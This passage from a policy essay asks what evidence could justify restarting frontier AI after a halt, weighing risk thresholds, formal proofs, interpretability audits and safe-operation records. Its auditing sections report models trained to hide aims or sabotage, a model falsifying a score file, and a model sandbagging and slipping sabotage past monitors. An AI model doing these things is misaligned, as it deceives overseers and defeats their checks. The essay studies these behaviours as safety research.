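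A precisely worded condition can still contain a mistake. Finke considers asking an expert council to estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the agreement. As printed, the condition would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it than without it, which is presumably the reverse of what Finke intends.

### A stopping rule for the risk that may remain

The clause above doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that people could estimate p(t), the probability that restarting after t years causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that each year of delay loses a fraction c of the value that a successful restart would bring, whether through deaths that AI could have prevented, lost income or other dangers. The best time to restart is then the t that maximises

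V(t) = e^(−ct) × (1 − p(t)).

The first factor shrinks as the delay grows, and the second is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Let p start at 20% and halve every five years. It then falls at a continuous rate r = ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a year. A little more waiting lowers the logarithm of V at the rate c, through delay, and raises it at the rate r × p / (1 − p), through greater safety. At the best moment to restart the two are equal, which gives

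p = c / (c + r).

| Yearly cost of delay (c) | Restart after | Risk on restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 29 years | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | about 12.6 years | 3.5% |
| 2% | about 3.3 years | 12.6% |

All the inputs are invented, but what matters is how much the answer changes with c, and the choice of c depends largely on values. Someone concerned mainly with people who are ill today might choose a high c, while someone who thinks a few lost years matter little compared with humanity's whole future might choose a very low one. They could agree completely about the risk and still want restart dates 26 years apart.

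The starting risk affects how long people wait, but not the risk they accept. If p began at 40%, people with c at 0.5% would wait five years longer and restart at the same 3.5%. The speed of safety research changes both. If p began at its original level but took ten years to halve, they would restart after about 15.7 years at 6.7%, because further waiting would bring less benefit. If safety research made no progress, the formula implies restarting immediately at any risk short of certainty.

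Many people would find that absurd. It happens because the formula gives no value to life during the halt, so a halt that never ends scores zero. Anyone who thinks a world without superintelligence is worth keeping should add a term for it, which would make long or permanent halts score higher.

### Bostrom's and Jones's estimates

Bostrom does count the years people live before a launch. In his basic model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it works. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would give them longer lives on average at any risk below about 97%. When they can wait for safer systems, the best delay is still less than ten years in most of his cases. With a 20% starting risk that halves every five years, his formula gives a launch after about 2.2 years at a risk of about 15%, close to the 2% row above.

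These results depend on counting only the interests of people alive now. In a LessWrong reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct. He also notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best once future generations count, if the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

Bostrom's later models are more useful for drafting a condition. He assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have a highly capable system to study. The best pause therefore often comes between building that system and deploying it, and lasts months or a few years. When he adds safety tests, the best plan becomes a policy of launching sooner if tests go well and later if they go badly, instead of on a fixed date. A resumption condition is a policy of this kind. But Bostrom doubts that governments could specify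 sensible criteria precisely enough in practice.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction per year of use. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Under the common, more cautious assumption that it loses value faster, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use AI at all under either assumption.

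In Jones's second model, extinction is a one-off risk at the moment people adopt AI. The more cautious assumption gives a maximum acceptable risk of 4.9%, which rises to 29% if AI also halves death rates. Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI delivers unlimited consumption at once, the added weight lowers it from about 7% to 3%. If AI also halves death rates, the added weight raises it from about 30% to 91%, because those future people would live longer too. Jones adds that waiting may be best while researchers can still lower the risk, and that his cutoffs apply once they no longer can.

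### If nobody can measure the risk

One objection is that nobody knows p. Jones calls his own yearly risk figures "completely made up". Roussel and colleagues use 15% for the risk of catastrophe in a race to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that the studies behind the figure face significant model uncertainty. Their sources include median forecasts of around 5% for extinction and an earlier survey that gave a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes, a much broader category. If c is 0.5% and risk halves every five years, the halt would last 2.6 years for a starting risk of 5%, 10.5 years for 15%, and 15.8 years for 31%.

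Tests may not narrow the range of possible risk much. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 3.5% risk would pass five independent tests in a row 84% of the time, and one with a 12.6% risk would pass them 51% of the time. Five passes therefore do little to help a review body tell the two systems apart, even if only the first has an acceptable risk.

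The objection is a strong reason to keep p out of the condition. A clause such as "when the risk is below 3.5%" would lead each side to hire forecasters who gave the answer it wanted. But any decision to restart accepts some level of risk, even if the condition doesn't state a number. While drafting, the parties can use the stopping rule to find out whether they disagree about the danger, the speed of safety research or the harm from waiting. They can then decide how demanding the observable requirements should be. If they want the risk below 3.5% and have only tests as weak as those in Bostrom's model, they should require far more than five passes, or a different kind of evidence.

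## Requiring a mathematical proof of safety

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification under stated assumptions. Such a proof could in principle be better evidence than a handful of tests, because it covers every case that its assumptions allow, including those no tester would think of. PauseAI is asking for this kind of evidence when it demands provably safe AI. Anyone who asks for a formal guarantee has to decide who writes the specification and who checks the assumptions.

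### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

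One example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification sets a limit on the risk of harmful uses. The verifier must show that a sequence's risk is below the limit before the machine may produce it.

Each part can be weak or strong.

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that researchers have proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
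| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | A complete encoding of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proof, short enough for people to read, that limits the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee fairly broadly. Their definition includes a full proof, a proven limit on the probability of failure, and an estimate that approaches the correct limit as the verifier uses more computation. A clause that required only "a quantitative safety guarantee" would let a developer choose the weakest of these, so the drafter should state how strong each part must be.

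The verifier can check either the AI system itself or each of its outputs. Checking outputs does not require anyone to understand the system, because nothing the system proposes takes effect without approval. But this works only if the system has no other way to affect the world. The Hugging Face breach suggests that developers cannot yet assume this, even during tests.

### A proof about two neurons

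An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant. In a common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input, x, and two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

output y = a + b

Suppose the world model is that x always lies between 0 and 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. The specification holds because y = x + (1 − x) = 1. People can see this at a glance for two neurons, but a large network needs an automatic method.

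Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest methods, carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method does not account for b falling as a rises. The verifier can tighten them by splitting the input range at 0.5 and repeating the calculation for each half. Both halves give an upper limit of 1.5, which completes the proof.

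Now add a layer that replaces a and b with two new values:

a′ = max(0, 2a + b − 1)

b′ = max(0, a + 2b − 1)

Since a + b = 1, the new values equal the old ones and the output is still 1, but interval arithmetic raises the upper limit on y from 2 to 4. Each additional copy of the layer triples the gap between the upper limit and the true value.

| Extra layers | True output | Upper limit without splitting | Equal pieces needed to prove y ≤ 1.5 |
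|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 54 |
| 4 | 1 | 82 | 162 |

With ten extra layers, the limit is 59,050 and the proof needs 118,098 pieces. Splitting is even harder with more inputs, because halving the range of each of 100 inputs produces more than 10³⁰ combinations. Better methods track how neurons vary together, which gives tighter limits but takes more computation per layer.

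The result also depends on the world model. If x turned out to be 2, the original network would output 2 and violate the specification, although every step of the proof would still be valid.

### Extracting a program from a network

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a four-step approach that avoids proving properties of large neural networks directly. They argue that networks are exceptionally good at learning, but that once training ends, ordinary software could run the learned algorithm about as efficiently.

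1. Developers train a network to do a task.
2. An AI system with access to the weights uses interpretability tools to extract the algorithm that the network has learned.
3. The AI system rewrites the algorithm as ordinary code.
4. It then proves that the code meets a specification that humans have written with AI assistance.

Tegmark and Omohundro want proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof a machine can check. They also want powerful chips to run only such code.

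The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. A review body could therefore accept a proof from an AI system it distrusted. If member governments distrusted one another, each could write its own checker.

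Researchers have made this work on small problems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add binary numbers. An automatic method turned it into Python code, and his team proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of extraction on 62 small tasks with bits and whole numbers, which recovered correct programs for 32. The researchers had already excluded tasks that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the other 30 were failures of extraction.

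In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They show that, under a simplifying assumption, a transformer can be translated exactly into a simple programming language. The translated program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they remove parts that have little effect. This often produced short, readable programs from models that could handle longer inputs than those in training, but extraction failed on models that could not. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) developed automatic methods for verifying programs in a closely related language.

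Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. That standard is useful for research but too weak for a safety proof, because the model may behave differently on the remaining inputs. A developer could avoid this problem by running the program instead of the model, as Tegmark and Omohundro intend, but would lose any ability that the extraction missed. It is also unclear whether a frontier model contains a compact algorithm to extract. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so modelling the world may be easier than making the AI system understandable.

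### What people have verified so far

The seL4 microkernel is probably the most encouraging success. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do. Tegmark and Omohundro write that producing seL4 and the proofs of its properties took "gargantuan effort". In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports this result in *Safeguarded AI* but adds that proving has scaled poorly to larger systems.

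The seL4 case shows that proofs can help against intelligent opponents. But programmers wrote the kernel's code and knew what each part was for, whereas training produces a frontier model's weights without any such design. Attackers have also broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, according to Dalrymple and colleagues.

The unsigned web page *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the current limit of formal verification for neural networks at around one million neurons in specialised cases. This figure is only a rough guide, and it matters less than which properties can be verified. A typical one is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the output much. A review body could not use a proof of local robustness to determine whether a model might evade monitoring.

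### Specifying "harmless"

Suppose a developer has to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes is harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A proxy for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

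Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and suggest starting with narrower specifications. People could prove, for example, that nobody can log in to a machine without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, replies that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating entire human bodies for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. A commenter objected that the proposals concern narrower questions about what a synthesiser can make. That is a fair answer for known pathogens, but a list of them would not include one that an AI system had just invented.

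### When the world model is wrong

Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them a guarantee that software bugs would not cause a failure, but not that the rover would land. According to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. A proof about an AI system's code could similarly leave most of the danger unaddressed.

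Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps remains safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 100,000, this lower bound is 99% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 100,000. They therefore suggest approving systems for limited periods and monitoring them for signs that the model is wrong. They note that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes these explicit so that outsiders can challenge them.

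They also reply that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is less helpful during a halt, because the systems able to build those models may be the ones the halt forbids.

Even an accurate proof gives no assurance if the system being run is not the one it describes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the two match. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concludes that guaranteeing a match would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would probably not accept. This objection is weaker under a treaty like MIRI's, which would already place large clusters in monitored facilities.

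### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, states that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. A review body therefore cannot obtain a program that correctly classifies every possible AI system as safe or unsafe.

The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems, especially ones designed for verification, as the proofs about seL4 show. A review body needs only a checker that recognises valid proofs, and it can refuse any system submitted without a valid proof. This would turn away some safe systems, which is a consequence of putting the burden of proof on developers. The theorem also does not apply to a fixed network that processes inputs of limited length, because a computer could in principle check every case, although the number of cases is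 an obstacle in practice.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because computers have a finite number of states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some violation of it that a powerful AI system might find. This is right in principle, but the shortest proof could be too long for anyone to find or store, so a developer's failure to produce one is only weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

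### Cheaper proofs and ARIA's change of course

AI systems have become much better at proving theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that a 2022 system could prove 82.6% of the theorems in the Metamath library. In May 2026, Ammann cited later work on Olympiad-level formal mathematics and was planning for fleets of AI agents that would produce verified software at a scale humans could not match.

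As proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specification and the assumptions around it. AI can help by proposing specifications or finding cases where two versions give different results, but people still have to decide which version they want. Easier proofs also give developers a new way to game a condition, because they could submit thousands of valid proofs about properties that hardly matter. The review body should therefore choose the properties before it sees any proofs.

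The Safeguarded AI programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million, has changed direction partly because of this progress. In 2024, it originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying gatekeeper.

In November 2025 the programme dropped its strand on training specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million from that strand to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its latest call, which closed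 on 1 July 2026, sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it could produce verified software for containing AI systems or enforcing a compute cap, but its current plan does not include proving that a frontier model is safe.

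### A clause for narrow uses

A review body could apply a condition like this one, in which the period is a placeholder.

> The review body shall permit a developer to operate an AI system above the compute cap for one listed use if a checker chosen by the body accepts a proof that every output the system can release meets the specification for that use. The body must have published the specification before the developer applied, and experts appointed by the body must have approved the world model. Inspectors must confirm that the hardware, software and weights match those in the proof. If monitors detect conditions outside the world model, a verified backup system shall take over. Permission lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new ruling.

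Reviewers would have little room to disagree about the proof, but they would still need judgment to approve the world model. The requirement suits uses such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers can define failure fairly precisely. It would rule out a general-purpose assistant, because nobody could write the specification.

The clause also does not cover training. A developer cannot prove anything about a system until it is finished, so permission to train would require other evidence, perhaps including proofs about the facility that contains the system. A thief who copied the weights could run them without the verifier, unless all chips blocked unapproved code. And the proof would show only that the released outputs met the specification, so the system might still be misaligned and the public might still object to its use.

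Finke sketches a broader condition that would relax the limits once developers had provably safe systems that could deliver a significant share of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI. A proof about one tiny program would then not be enough to end the halt. But Finke also notes that many AI developers treat provable safety as intractable. If they are right, a halt that could end only by meeting this condition would be permanent in practice.

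## Requiring that a model's internal workings can be read

A review body that cannot get a proof of alignment could ask to examine the model's internal computations instead. Interpretability methods use these computations to work out what a model represents and why it acts as it does. A deceptive model could write whatever its testers want to hear, but disguising the computations that produce its words seems much harder. Researchers can develop these methods on existing models, so the work can continue during a halt.

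A condition that required only "mature interpretability" would be as vague as one that required safe AI. Finke sketches a strict version, in which the limits relax once an exhaustive set of intelligible features can explain the outputs of a model above a set capability, but adds that researchers have not agreed on a precise test for this. A less demanding version would require a detector that finds hidden aims, at a known miss rate, in models where nobody planted them. Without the miss rate, a review body cannot tell how much to trust a result that finds no hidden aims. The detector has to work on aims that arise by accident because those are the ones people fear in a new model.

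### Extracting features from a network

Some of a model's neurons respond to one recognisable concept, but most respond to a mix of unrelated ones. Amodei explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this arrangement, called superposition, lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Their two values define a point on a plane, and each concept gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. If only one concept is active, anyone who knows the three directions can tell which. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and the neurons look the same as when none is active. The scheme works only because concepts rarely occur together.

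Researchers call such directions features. To find them in a model, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal values from a long list of candidate directions while using only a few at a time. People or AI systems then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Researchers can check a label by strengthening the feature. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

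Most interpretability researchers work within this approach, according to Finke, who cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). But a complete inventory is a long way off. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers don't know the true total, so they couldn't tell when the inventory was complete. The autoencoder also rebuilds the internal values imperfectly, and the part it fails to rebuild has no labels.

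One commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) suggested running only the part of a model that people understand, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another doubted this was feasible, because the best explanations so far covered perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they addressed.

### Blind audits

Researchers can still test whether their tools can find one deliberately hidden feature of a model. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a secret aim, and another group searches for it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its training rewards. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

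People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun using AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent with chat and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of one open model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. An agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

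With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI system to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, and did not look inside the model. Interpretability tools helped with some models, but on average they made the agent less successful with those that had the stronger training against confessing. One tool, which changed numerical values inside the model to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered model admitted to faults it did not have.

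These figures probably overstate what a review body could expect, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had something to find. Without models that had nothing to find, the test also gives no rate of false alarms. However, some of the failures may not be the auditor's fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. Its control was a smaller model than the one used for the main AuditBench results, so those results may be less affected.

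In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated agent, correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs. The audit was an easy case because nobody had trained the models to hide what they were doing.

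### The shared workspace that Anthropic found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for reading some of what a model computes but does not write (Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). A language model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. The final version of h determines what the model writes next.

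The lens measures how a small change to h at an earlier layer would alter the final layer, both at that position and later in the text. For layer ℓ, the researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t and t′ ≥ t.

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Multiplying h by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model produce, now or later.

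In an experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" without writing "spider". A lens for reading the model's internal activity shows "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of the calculation. The paper reports that such patterns cover a few dozen concepts at a time. With these patterns removed, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

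The lens has also picked up signs of bad intentions. Anthropic staff trained a model to write sabotaged code, and when it received ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" before the model had written anything. A case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is more relevant to a restart, because nobody had deliberately trained the model to misbehave. The model falsified a score file, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the figures. But anyone who checked the file could see the edit, so this case does not show that the lens can find an aim that leaves no other trace.

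Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so it could miss a harmful tendency that worked through the rest. Anthropic says Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

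### Written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

Better tools for reading a model's internals matter more because, as Pachocki warned, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Monitorability is how well a reader of that reasoning can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

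OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and get some sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from such tests, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

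The company also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, Astra may instead have misbehaved as often as Sol and been caught half as often. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but someone outside the company would want a monitor that missed the same share of misbehaviour in both models.

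Part of the trend may come from how developers build models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, which lets the model carry out some reasoning steps without putting them in natural language. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers objected that the original report had caused undue alarm, and said the company had set limits on the technique. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that examine more than a model's written reasoning.

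### What a clean result proves

Suppose a detector catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The value of a clean result also depends on how likely misalignment was before the test. If p is that prior probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(misaligned, given a clean result) = 0.10p / (0.10p + 0.95(1 − p)).

The table applies the rule to 1,000 models.

| | Prior of 50% | Prior of 10% |
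|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that pass | 50 | 10 |
| Sound models that pass | 475 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passes is misaligned | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Chance that a flagged model is misaligned | 94.7% | 66.7% |

Two reviewers could accept the same test result and still disagree about restarting, because one was more suspicious beforehand. A reviewer who initially put the chance of misalignment at 50%, and would accept at most 3.5%, should still refuse after a clean result. To satisfy that reviewer, the detector would have to miss no more than about 3.4% of misaligned models. Repeating the same scan would add little, since it would probably miss the same model again for the same reason.

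A clean result from a weaker detector is only weak evidence that a model is aligned. The average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models was 22.2%. If a detector caught that share of misaligned models and still wrongly flagged 5% of aligned ones, a clean result would lower a 50% prior probability of misalignment only to 45%, and a 10% prior only to 8.3%.

Developers could also make a good detector less informative by submitting many models. If each variant of a misaligned model had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten variants passed would be 65%.

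### From planted aims to natural ones

A detector's miss rate can only be measured on models whose aims are already known, and at present those are mostly models with planted aims. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit. They planted each behaviour through a short period of extra training, which changes a small and interpretable part of the model's representations. An aim that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

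*How to train your model organism* (2026) offers some evidence for this worry. Among models with a planted gender bias, those that kept more of the original model's chat quality tended to reveal less of the bias through the Jacobian lens. The correlation was moderate (−0.40), but an aim that arose naturally might involve no loss of quality at all. The tools' usefulness also depended on the bias. All three interpretability methods helped an auditor find race bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

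The way a behaviour is planted also matters. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. Nobody knows whether models whose aims arose naturally would resemble either group.

Natural aims could be easier to find in some respects, since AuditBench's models were specially trained not to confess. But another commenter on Nanda's post points out that companies work much harder on a commercial model's friendly manner than researchers do on a test model's. Prompting might then reveal less about commercial models than AuditBench suggests, and reading their internals might be comparatively more useful.

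A review body could narrow the gap by keeping copies of models that misbehaved without anyone intending it, such as those in the Hugging Face breach, and having auditors who don't know what happened examine them. The resulting miss rate would still be too low, because the collection would contain only misbehaviour that people had discovered.

### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. But a detector that found 60% of problems would meet the 2027 goal and still be too weak for a resumption condition. Amodei opposed legally requiring interpretability scans at that stage because it was unclear what companies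 should be required to do.

Nanda argued the same year that neither interpretability nor testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. As a rough standard for high reliability, he suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. One of his reasons was that researchers can find evidence of deception but cannot easily prove its absence. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to reliable safeguards. He held his new view with limited confidence, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that people cannot foresee.

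Nanda has since changed his research to match. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's move from trying to understand models completely to work that it can test on today's models. Introducing an interview with him published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Wiblin writes that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda says he has become a convert to probes, simple classifiers that test for one property in a model's internal values. He wants a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence.

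Anthropic has made progress towards Amodei's goal, and the Jacobian lens is already useful in its audits. But in *AuditBench*, which several Anthropic researchers co-wrote, interpretability tools did worse than the best prompting tools, on models far less capable than frontier models. Meeting the goal by 2027 would take a large improvement. Even if Anthropic meets it, Nanda could be right, because detecting most problems is much easier than ruling out deception almost completely. Requiring near certainty from interpretability could therefore make a halt permanent, just as requiring provable safety could.

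### A clause for reading a model

Like a proof, an inspection of a model's internals is possible only after the model is trained. The requirement therefore fits best when the review body is deciding whether a larger model that it allowed only for testing may be used. The numbers are again placeholders.

A developer may put the new model into use only if auditors chosen by the review body, with full access to its weights, find no hidden aim in it. The auditors must first have passed a blind test on models of similar design. The test must include sound models, models with aims planted by at least three training methods, and models that misbehaved without anyone intending it. The auditors must identify at least 90% of the misaligned models in each group and flag no more than 5% of the sound ones. The developer must not have used the auditors' tools in training, and may resubmit a flagged model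 once. The new model's written reasoning must be no harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Requiring 90% in each group prevents good results on easy models from hiding failures on hard ones. The test also needs enough models to support that figure. No published method comes close to 90% on AuditBench's harder groups, so the clause could not be met today. Even if a model met it, the more suspicious reviewer in the table would still see a 9.5% chance that the model is misaligned. The body should therefore treat the clause as necessary and ask for other evidence as well.

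The ban on training with the auditors' tools responds to another of Anthropic's results. Researchers there trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace during tasks, and it behaved less dishonestly. This is an encouraging way to train models, but it also means that training can change what auditors read. A developer under pressure to pass an audit might train a model to show the right words without behaving better.

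GPT-6 Astra would have failed the last requirement, although OpenAI's own tests found it better aligned than its predecessor.

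## Requiring a record of safe operation

People trust a type of aircraft or a medicine partly because many others have used it without harm. A review body could ask for similar evidence about AI, such as a million completed tasks or two years of use without a serious incident. Counting incidents doesn't require a proof or a way to read a model's internals. But the record has to be long enough to support the claim, and it has to come from conditions similar to those after the restart.

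### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be one task. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells nobody anything about the next. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

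Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000,000. Drug regulators use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

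Developers can fail this test even when their systems are acceptably safe. The table shows how often systems with different true failure rates would complete 3,000 trials without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A system twice as safe as the condition demands would usually fail the test. Developers would therefore want a longer test that tolerates a few failures, which is reasonable if each failure does little harm. Such a test makes no sense for failures that must never happen. For those, even a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 may be too high, because a model that did ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

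### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

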